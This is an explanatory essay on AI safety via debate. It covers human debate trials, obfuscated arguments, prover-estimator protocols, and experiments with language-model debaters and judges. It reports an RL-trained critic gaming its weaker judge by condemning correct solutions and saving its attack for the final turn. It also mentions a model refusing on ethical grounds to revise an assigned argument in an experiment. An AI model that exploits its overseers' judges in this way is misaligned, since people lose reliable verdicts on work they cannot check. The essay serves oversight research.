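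### Four ways to show a debate to a judge

Experimenters don't have to choose between a conversation in one room and a silent transcript.

| Setting | Tells that reach the judge | Can the judge ask? | Cost in judge time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live speech | Voice, face and pauses | Yes, at any moment | The whole debate |
| Live text | Pauses before each answer | Yes, at any moment | The whole debate, including the wait for answers |
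| Delayed text, with both statements released together | Mostly wording, such as an evasive answer | Yes, between rounds | Reading and writing, possibly spread over days |
| Finished transcript | Mostly wording | No | Reading only |

Live speech seems the worst choice for a trial, since live text allows the same questions while hiding the debaters' voices and faces. Delayed text also hides their pauses, but its main drawback is that judges lose track of the debate, as apparently happened to the judge who blamed their state of mind the week before.

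The quantum debate combined two of these settings, with one judge asking questions and others reading the transcript. If a live debate takes two hours and a transcript takes 20 minutes to read, one live judge and nine readers need five hours in total, while ten live judges need 20. But the ten verdicts then concern a single debate, so they are better evidence about judges than about whether honest debaters usually win.

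The readers should also not see what the first judge thinks. When Khan and colleagues used the New York University transcripts to train an AI judge, they removed the human judge's last comment because it often showed which answer the judge was leaning towards. For human readers, experimenters could keep the judge's questions and delete the opinions.

Letting debaters see the judge's opinions may also cause problems. In the New York University study, both debaters could see the judge's current probabilities. These might help an honest debater notice that the judge has misunderstood something, but a liar can use them to find out which version of a false story is persuading the judge. A trial could test which effect is larger by letting judges ask questions in every debate and showing debaters the probabilities in only half.

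## Structured rounds and cross-examination: stopping a liar who has time to think

A liar with time to think can change his story whenever somebody gets close to the false part. OpenAI's team ran into this problem in the second half of 2019, when it tried slow, written debates between people. The judges could not rush the liar or listen for a change in his voice, so the honest debater had to win on the arguments, and at first often failed to.

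### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

The team tried several subjects, including texts that the judge could see only in short quotations, before it settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. These are short problems that need a careful understanding of physics but little calculation. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the solver must work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises. The judge has to deal with confusing, unfamiliar concepts, as people will have to when they supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

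Good questions were hard to find because judges had to get them wrong often, while the debaters had to know the answer and be able to explain it. A question about slinkies (toy springs) failed because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could convincingly explain the spring's behaviour, even though videos clearly show it. With other questions, somebody realised only when trying to write the dishonest argument that the "wrong" answer was quite reasonable on one reading.

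According to *Writeup*, the team originally planned to show finished transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. These were judges' accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer. But the workers tried to finish as fast as possible, and screening for smart ones did not solve this, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters.

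Even these judges could spend an hour on a debate and still get it wrong, so careless judging no longer explained the failures. The team then turned its attention to the rules.

It also set a much higher target. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. A small improvement over a baseline would not show that honesty has the systematic advantage predicted by the theory of debate. A high target is also quick to test. A judge who is right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting three or more out of five debates wrong, so a few failures are enough to tell the experimenters to revise the rules.

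From then on, the team mostly ran debates internally. When a format failed, it tried to describe the problem precisely, changed the rules and started again. This method finds faults quickly but gives little evidence of how outsiders would judge. When the team later hired judges online again, it needed a screening test. It accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong (Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*, 2020).

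### How liars escaped in free text

The team had expected the honest debater to find the flaw in the liar's argument and keep the debate on it. A debater who can do that forces the liar to avoid saying anything that looks clearly false on close inspection. But in free-text debates, the liar refused to stay on the point, for example by complaining that a question was too vague to answer.

In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked the liar to imagine that the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The honest debater then asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the ice melted, whatever the variation. To avoid answering, the liar asked what "varying density" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant. He then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities.

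This reply is effective because an honest debater might have written it too. The honest debater now has about 60 words to explain what he meant, answer the new question and repeat his own, and the liar can then pretend to misunderstand him again. A judge who doesn't know physics can't easily tell whether the liar is dodging an important question or asking for a necessary clarification. The debaters often just repeated their most convincing point in slightly different words, which didn't narrow the dispute.

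### Rounds that narrow to one claim

The revised rules required an answer to each objection and gave the debate a definite path:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each supports a main claim with two to four smaller claims.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument. An objection may attack one of the smaller claims or the way they fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to his argument. If he concedes one, it becomes part of his argument. If he challenges it, he accepts that the whole debate may depend on it.
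4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection. The team calls this step recursion.
5. The debate ends when no challenged objection remains or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins this narrow dispute wins the debate.

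The liar can no longer ignore an objection, because he must concede it or defend his claim against it. The judge may check earlier rounds to see what the words in the last one mean, but does not have to weigh two long cases against each other.

The team had not worked out how to choose among several challenged objections, so it let the liar choose. This makes the test harder for the honest debater, so a format that works under this rule should also work when somebody else chooses. For later versions, the team considered choosing at random between the two debaters' preferences. But a liar could then return to the same question every time his preference was picked, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could settle. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to deduct a small part of a debater's score when he chose where the debate went next.

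### Counting the primes up to 20

The team illustrated the rules with a dispute that is easy to check. The liar claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). As part of the case, the liar says that five of the nine are no greater than 10. The honest debater says that only four are, the liar challenges this, and the next round is about the numbers up to 10.

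The liar now says there are three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. Either claim can be true on its own, because he can count 5 in whichever range the honest debater attacks, but no single reading of "between" makes the whole argument work.

| Where the liar counts 5 | Primes "between 0 and 5" | Primes "between 5 and 10" | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the lower range | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second count is false |
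| Only in the upper range | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The first count is false |
| In both ranges | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | Both counts are true, but they include 5 twice |

Before objecting, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means. The liar answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater now knows that the second count is false, and objects that this range contains only one prime. In the last round, the judge sees the liar's definition next to the claim and has to check only the numbers from 6 to 10.

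### What the judge should assume

The team told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A judge who finds convincing evidence that a debater lied should therefore rule against him, and can accept any claim both debaters agree on. This is much easier than weighing two complete arguments about physics.

The assumption will sometimes be false when the debaters are free to choose their answers, because both may lie. *Writeup* argues that this does not change the best strategy. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, a debater does best by being honest, however the judge treats two liars. But having two liars may matter while a system is still learning. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a debater may gain nothing by lying slightly less. One reader replied that the judge would usually catch the more blatant liar first, so lying less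 would bring some reward.

A second instruction was less successful. If a debate ended early because the debaters had conceded every objection, judges were to assume that each objection was probably valid. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and the liar thinks of an objection that would give the liar a 15% chance in a new round. The liar should raise it, since his current chance is only 10%. Challenging the objection would lower the honest debater's chance to 85%, while conceding it might lower his chance only to 88%. In that case he should concede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection. The team was fairly sure that its instruction was wrong for this reason, but had no replacement.

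### Questioning an earlier version of the opponent

Structured rounds force a liar to respond to an objection, but he can still wait to hear it before deciding what his words meant. The liar in the iceberg debate got away with two meanings of "displacement" this way. Cross-examination prevents this by letting a debater question an earlier version of his opponent, from just after the opponent wrote the disputed words and before he knew which part of his argument would be attacked.

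In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. If the earlier liar says the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilled water. If he says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

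The liar might also refuse to give a clear answer. But then he can't easily rely on the claim later, because the honest debater can quote his refusal. The team hoped this would be enough, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

All this questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the question and answer that a debater chooses to quote. A debater can therefore ask about many details without using up the judge's 10 minutes. He may also ask the earlier version the same question about ten times and pick one answer. If the liar would contradict himself one time in ten, the chance of at least one contradiction in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

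This right can also hurt an honest debater. If he words an answer badly 5% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one bad answer about 40% of the time, and the liar can quote that one. It would be fairer to show the judge how often each answer came up.

In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. With unlimited computing power, debaters could settle every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. This class includes everything in PSPACE, the limit for debate without cross-examination. The practical evidence is limited. *Writeup* reports that the rule seemed to help and looked promising in several examples, but it gives no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how close the debates came to the 90% target.

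The team also suspected that the game under this rule had no equilibrium, or stable best strategy, which could make training on it unstable. A liar's copies need to agree with each other without being predictable to an opponent who thinks exactly as they do. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose unless they choose the same move, but they have no secret way to agree on one. Any method that lets them coordinate also lets their opponents predict the move.

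#### Substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team designed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer in cross-examination may take the debate back to the relevant round. The opponent confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there. Once they finish a debate without going back, each could predict every answer that mattered, which works much like fixing the answers in advance.

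This depends on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep going back forever. The team accepted that weakness in trials with people, who only had to imitate the rule. It wanted to find out whether the rule would work for AI systems, which developers can actually copy.

The second substitute uses teams of two and had not been tested when *Writeup* appeared. Suppose Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Alice suspects that Bob has changed the meaning of something he wrote earlier, so she asks a question about it, which Bob answers. Bob's partner then comes in, reads the debate only up to that statement, along with any notes Bob has left, and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and tries to guess which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

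Bob therefore has a good reason to leave clear notes about what he means. But readers soon noticed that a blind guess is right half the time, even if Bob's answers are perfectly consistent. A team with a 20% chance of convincing the judge should therefore always make a challenge. A later version removed the guess and had Bob's partner answer the cross-examination in his place.

#### Why a faster liar gains nothing

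Quick questioning also exposes liars through inconsistency, but only if they can't invent a consistent story quickly. In cross-examination, the earlier liar could have a week to answer and still not know which half of his argument the opponent will attack. If he prepares well enough to always give the same definition, the flaw in his argument stays in one place, where the honest debater can find it.

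In the experiment with handwritten digits, precommitment helped the honest player even without time pressure. Cross-examination applies precommitment to every detail of an argument. This makes it a better model for debates between AI systems than a 15-second deadline, provided the honest debater can recognise the flaw once the liar has committed to it.

### Arguments too big for either side

Sometimes the honest debater can't find the flaw in a false argument. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets must go equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, according to which the pressure in a flowing liquid is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and its water would go farther. As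 the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

Cross-examination doesn't help when neither debater knows where the flaw in the liar's argument is, because the liar can answer every question consistently and sincerely. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and said they had no solution.

For example, take a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without finding either factor. A liar who says it is prime can divide all the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which. No known method does this fast enough.

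Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They worried more about a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that seems 50% likely, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. In formal logic, exactly one of these two claims is false, but nobody knows which. The liar then defends each claim with two more, built in the same way.

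After ten rounds of this, the liar's argument rests on 1,024 small claims, exactly one of which is false. An honest debater who has to guess at every fork has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. If the judge checks a claim at random, it will almost certainly be true.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones may also be long and depend on every step. A liar could claim that an honest argument must also contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build long arguments with hard-to-find flaws for every physics question they had studied. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so it is unclear how many a determined search would find.

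They concluded that debate can verify an argument if it is small enough to check, or if it stays correct unless it contains many errors. A random search is much more likely to find one of many errors than to find a lone error.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol built around arguments that can tolerate errors. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

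Alice earns more the further Bob's probability is from the truth, if she correctly said whether it was too high or too low. The protocol checks Bob's probability for a claim against the probabilities he gives for its parts, except in the last round, when it checks against a human judgment.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, he is off by at most one percentage point. Alice earns very little, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

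The same defence can defeat an honest argument. If a correct argument has 100 independent steps and Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. Alice knows he is wrong, but she can't point to any probability that is off by more than one percentage point.

The protocol therefore works only if the honest prover can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with an example in which two thirds of studies find a drug effective and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

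If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's case even when she is right. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the question then gets no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens with many questions. They add that debate would still need both reliable human judgments and evidence that AI systems are not deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward.

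The mathematical guarantee has other limits. The prover must be able to answer her own smaller claims, and the estimator wins against false arguments only on average over many questions. Each additional claim in a round multiplies his computation by eight, so four claims multiply it by 4,096 and ten by more than a billion. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers corrected by changing the definition of stability.

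*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these limits with a simpler rule. Bob may either win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick one of her claims for the next round. If she says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her and in fact most don't, at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support her, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by picking one of them at random. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn her majority, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

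Honesty is now the best strategy on each question, but the new protocol covers the same class of stable arguments as the old one. It can also require thousands of human judgments. With ρ at 4 and five rounds, one debate may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, so a 95% chance of catching it would take about 3,100 debates, each ending in a human judgment. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better unless it assumes something about how people reach their judgments.

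OpenAI's physics puzzles would be a hard test for either protocol, because explanations in physics are often chains in which every step has to be correct. An honest debater could make his case more stable by finding several independent arguments for the same answer. For the two pipes, he could give a direct calculation as well as the argument about perpetual motion. If either is enough on its own, the conclusion still holds when the other contains an error.

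## Which rules still matter when the debaters are AI systems

When language models play both debaters, the main reason for a pace limit no longer applies. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes about as much computation in a false sentence as in a true one. It can describe an imaginary cat as quickly as a real dog, so the 15-second trick would not expose a lying model.

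A delay could still hint that a debater is defending the wrong answer, because many models write out private reasoning before they answer and might reason for longer when their answer is wrong. Experimenters can hide the delay by showing the judge both statements at once, which adds almost no time, unlike in a slow debate between people.

### Does lying cost a model anything?

The nearest equivalent of thinking time for a model is computation. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a forum post by a former competitive debater, suggests limiting each speech by tokens instead of minutes. It also suggests a separate allowance of reasoning tokens, like the preparation time that policy debate teams use between speeches. The post reports no experiments testing these ideas.

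Khan and colleagues let some debaters write up to 32 drafts of each argument. Another model, which could not read the story, picked the draft most likely to persuade a judge. More drafts give a debater more chances to find a good argument, as extra time does for a person. Twenty versions of the debaters, built from four language models, then played a tournament with an AI judge. Khan and colleagues rated them with the Elo system, which estimates a chess player's skill from wins and losses.

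Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. When two copies of the same model debated, the judge was more accurate if the model was a stronger debater. Human judges also did worse when the debaters were weaker models.

Extra drafts had the opposite effect in consultancy, where they helped consultants with a wrong answer more than those with a correct one, and the judge's accuracy fell. Giving a model more computation therefore seems much safer when it has an opponent.

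Lying may also take more drafts. The ratings of a liar's 16 drafts varied much more than those of an honest debater's, so a liar with only one draft is more likely to have a bad one. This disadvantage shrinks as drafts become easier to produce. Khan and colleagues measured how persuasive the models were, not how often they contradicted themselves, so their results can't show whether a model that invents ten details is more likely to contradict itself than one that reports ten true ones.

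They also don't show that honesty will keep its advantage against any debater, however strong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

### Liars that give up

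AI debaters can still reveal that they are lying, though through their text rather than their voice. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Concessions became more common when the researchers had a second model criticise a draft and asked the debater to improve it, since no honest improvement could make a false case sound. Debaters defending wrong answers were also more likely than honest ones to mention in their arguments that they had received criticism. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise an argument.

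Khan and colleagues attribute the concessions to the models' earlier training on human feedback, which encourages honesty. They gave both debaters nearly identical instructions, discarded drafts that mentioned the criticism, and picked questions with a plausible wrong answer and a long story to quote from. Changing the instructions did not stop the concessions on exam questions about academic subjects, where a wrong answer is much harder to defend. David Africa, a former debating champion who has run experiments with AI debaters, likewise complains in a reply to the forum post that the models are too eager to agree.

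When an AI debater assigned to lie concedes instead, it distorts the trial in the same way as a human liar's stutter. If the liar always gave up, judges would be right every time, and the experimenters would learn nothing about a model trained to win. Slowing the debate down cannot help. Experimenters need to count concessions separately and, preferably, use debaters that try equally hard on both sides. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate will work with deceptive models.

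### Human judges and AI debaters

In their main experiment, Khan and colleagues gave the same questions to human judges and an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Neither kind of judge could read the stories.

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Longer transcripts can't explain the advantage of debate. A consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so both formats had the same 900-word limit. Khan and colleagues added this control during their pilot experiments because they suspected that length might explain debate's better results.

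Accuracy in debates also rose, from 88% to between 95% and 98%, when the researchers combined several judges' verdicts on each question and gave more weight to confident judges. Having six people read one short transcript may therefore be a better use of time than having one person read a very long one, at least when the judges don't all make the same mistake.

These debaters date from 2023, and software could check every quotation against the stories, which is not possible for many real questions. In a separate test with the AI judge, accuracy fell when debaters could not use verified quotations. It was much higher when they could present only quotations and no arguments. Verified evidence therefore matters at least as much with an AI debater as with a person, because a model can instantly make up a detailed alternative story.

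*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on a harder kind of question, one on which judges start with strong opinions. One of the 121 claims about COVID-19 was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

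Each judge first said whether a claim was true. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them after each round. The instructions capped the length of each argument and suggested about 100 words of context and 100 of evidence. At that length, the six arguments total about 1,200 words, which take about six minutes to read at 200 words a minute. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

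Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The final ten-point gap probably overstates the advantage of debate, because the debate judges were a better group with more practice. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The improvement during the debates does not depend on the comparison with consultancy, but less careful judges might have improved less.

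The evidence was also weaker than in the story debates. Both sides could cite web pages, and the researchers deliberately gave the false side pages containing misinformation. Judges could not open the pages either side cited, so a citation could at best show that somebody had published a claim, not that it was true. This may be one reason debate helped less here than it did with the stories, although the judges' prior beliefs are another plausible reason.

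### Persuasion without an opponent

A consultancy tests how well an AI system can persuade someone when no opponent answers it. In 140 of the short sessions that Rahman and colleagues ran, the judge started with the correct answer and the AI consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of these judges still had the correct answer at the end.

In debates, judges gave up a correct answer 12% to 20% of the time, depending on how confident they were at the start. The difference between the two formats is large, though some of it may again be due to the choice of judges. In both formats, the models relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely on emotional appeals, so the difference isn't simply due to gentler persuasion in the debates.

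Studies of how persuasive an AI system is in conversation can't settle whether debate works. A model may change many minds in such a study by making one claim after another, but in a debate the opponent would dispute those claims. The results do show what would happen if the opponent failed to keep up, or if the judge stopped reading before the reply.

### Length limits protect the reader

A human debater who faces 48 false claims runs out of time to refute them. An AI opponent can write all 48 refutations within minutes, so the Gish gallop loses its original advantage. But the judge still has to read everything. If each false claim takes 20 words and each refutation takes 120, the judge would have 6,720 words to read, which would take about 34 minutes at 200 words a minute. A judge with ten minutes would get through less than a third of them.

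Length limits matter more with AI debaters than with people, because typing speed doesn't limit how much an AI can write. The experimental evidence is clearest for AI judges. Khan and colleagues told the same models to write arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, then had the arguments compete. The longer arguments won more often, and the researchers concluded that their AI judge favoured length even when the longer argument was worse.

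Human judges seem less sensitive to length, at least within moderate limits. In one pilot experiment with 32 questions, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with ones of 300 to 350. Across all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, including earlier ones with no enforced limit, human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in debates where judges asked no questions. The experiments also differed in their questions and in other ways, so a small effect of length could easily have been missed. In a survey of 16 judges, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge, and another 38% saw no difference.

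This supports very short statements less than one might expect, but it doesn't show that length is harmless. Six arguments of 300 to 350 words come to about 2,000 words, which a judge can still read in ten minutes. The experiment did not test longer debates, and no one had trained its debaters to hide a weak case in long text. OpenAI's limit of 250 characters also looks too tight, because it left little room to explain an ambiguity.

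The unit used to measure the limit also matters. One question in the forum post is whether models under a token limit would develop a compressed language as unnatural as the fast speech of policy debaters. They might, especially if their judge is another model that can follow it. A human judge could discourage this by ignoring any argument that an ordinary reader would not understand. Experimenters could also set the limit by measuring how much people can read and remember.

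### Fewer replies, more copies

If judges have little time to read, later replies may be the best thing to cut. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, compared debate with "double consultancy", in which a judge reads a case for each answer but neither side responds to the other. Arnesen and colleagues reported that double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so most of debate's advantage came from seeing both sides rather than from the rebuttals.

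In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied strong AI debaters with weaker AI judges on code, logic and mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In an earlier version of their post, they reported that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals left the judges' performance essentially unchanged. They caution that rebuttals might still be valuable during training. A critic that expects a reply may learn not to make objections that the other side can easily refute.

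Cross-examination is much more practical with AI debaters, because developers can save a model's exact state and no longer need workarounds for being unable to copy a person. A judge could also read the finished transcript first and then question a saved copy about anything unclear.

### What happens when models train to win

Since debate is meant for training, the rules must also work against a debater that has played thousands of games. In an early attempt at such training, Anthropic (2023) set out to learn whether Claude 2-level models were good enough for debate research. It planned to train the judge together with the debaters and to leave a debate undecided if neither side made a complete case, which was meant to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments. According to Arnesen and colleagues, this work did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

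Arnesen and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate itself about stories. The judge was another AI model, and the debates had two simultaneous turns. Training the debater raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve accuracy in this way. The gain was small and limited to one task, but it was the first evidence that training debaters to win could make verdicts more accurate.

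Both studies assigned the debaters their answers, but Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, let one model choose its own. This proposer solved a competition mathematics problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was valid. The critic spoke once in the shorter version, while the longer one let the proposer reply and then gave the critic the last word. Training used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the critic was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

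The proposer's answers became more accurate in every run. With the weaker judge, both forms of debate gave better answers than training the proposer without a critic. Both gave worse answers than training the proposer directly on whether its solutions were correct, as Wells and colleagues had expected. With a judge as strong as the debaters, all the methods did about equally well.

At the same time, the critic learned to exploit the judge. It forcefully condemned every solution, including correct ones. In the longer version, it learned to sound satisfied at first and save its attack for the final turn. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. A judge as strong as the debaters was also affected, but more slowly and less severely.

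Oddly, the answers kept improving while the verdicts got worse. Wells and colleagues suggest that the proposer still did best by giving its best answer, even when the judge would probably reject it. Developers who want only the answers may be able to tolerate a dishonest critic. But in mathematics they can measure accuracy because they know the solutions. On questions that nobody can check, worsening verdicts might be the only warning, and developers could not see that the verdicts were getting worse.

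Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* raises the related concern that, on questions that are hard to verify, models may become convincing faster than they become accurate. The mathematics experiment can't rule this out. Wells and colleagues also acknowledge that they report only one set of training runs, from a single random starting point, and that they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic.

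*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports better results. In its experiments, debate maintained the judge's performance during reinforcement learning and prevented a late fall in answer accuracy, so training against a judge does not always make the judge worse. The details of the game probably matter a lot. Wells and colleagues blame the fact that the critic always gained by getting a solution rejected and always spoke last.

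#### Repairing the last word

Wells and colleagues suggest simultaneous final statements, or a large penalty for a critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious. Simultaneous statements would still leave the critic's last attack unanswered. The penalty depends on somebody recognising a spurious objection, and the weaker judge failed to do so.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends a rule from policy debate that bars speakers from introducing new arguments in the four closing speeches and has the side defending the proposal speak last. In a reply, Ethan Elasky suggests a more flexible rule, under which the judge ignores any objection not raised at the first opportunity, unless it responds to something new. One critic praised a solution first and attacked it at the end, and under Elasky's rule the judge would have ignored that attack.

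Elasky also explains why some human debating rules don't suit AI debaters. A human team has to present its whole case in its opening speeches. If AI debaters had to do the same, they could not follow a single path through a tree of arguments too large for the judge to read. Africa adds that extra roles and rules make it harder to predict what models will learn when they play against themselves.

OpenAI's structured rounds may be a better fix. A critic would have to name the faulty step rather than just call the solution inadequate, and the proposer could answer in the next round. The mathematics experiment had no such rule, but it would be easy to add one and see whether the weaker judge still rejects correct solutions.

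#### Too many debates for people to judge

Human judges cannot read all the debates needed for this kind of training. A typical run had 100 training steps with 512 debates each, or 51,200 in total. Wells and colleagues estimated the cost at about $250, or half a cent per debate. If a person spent ten minutes on each debate, the judging would take more than 8,500 hours, or over four years of full-time work.

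Wells and colleagues expect developers to use an AI judge and train it to agree with people on a small set of debates. A length limit then has to suit both the human judges and the AI judge. They seem to have chosen their own limit of 768 tokens per turn to control computing costs. Four public statements of that length come to roughly 2,300 words, more than a person can read in ten minutes. If the human judges can't follow the debates, the AI judge will learn from poor verdicts. It may also keep weaknesses that people don't share, such as a preference for long arguments, and the debaters will have 51,200 chances to find them.
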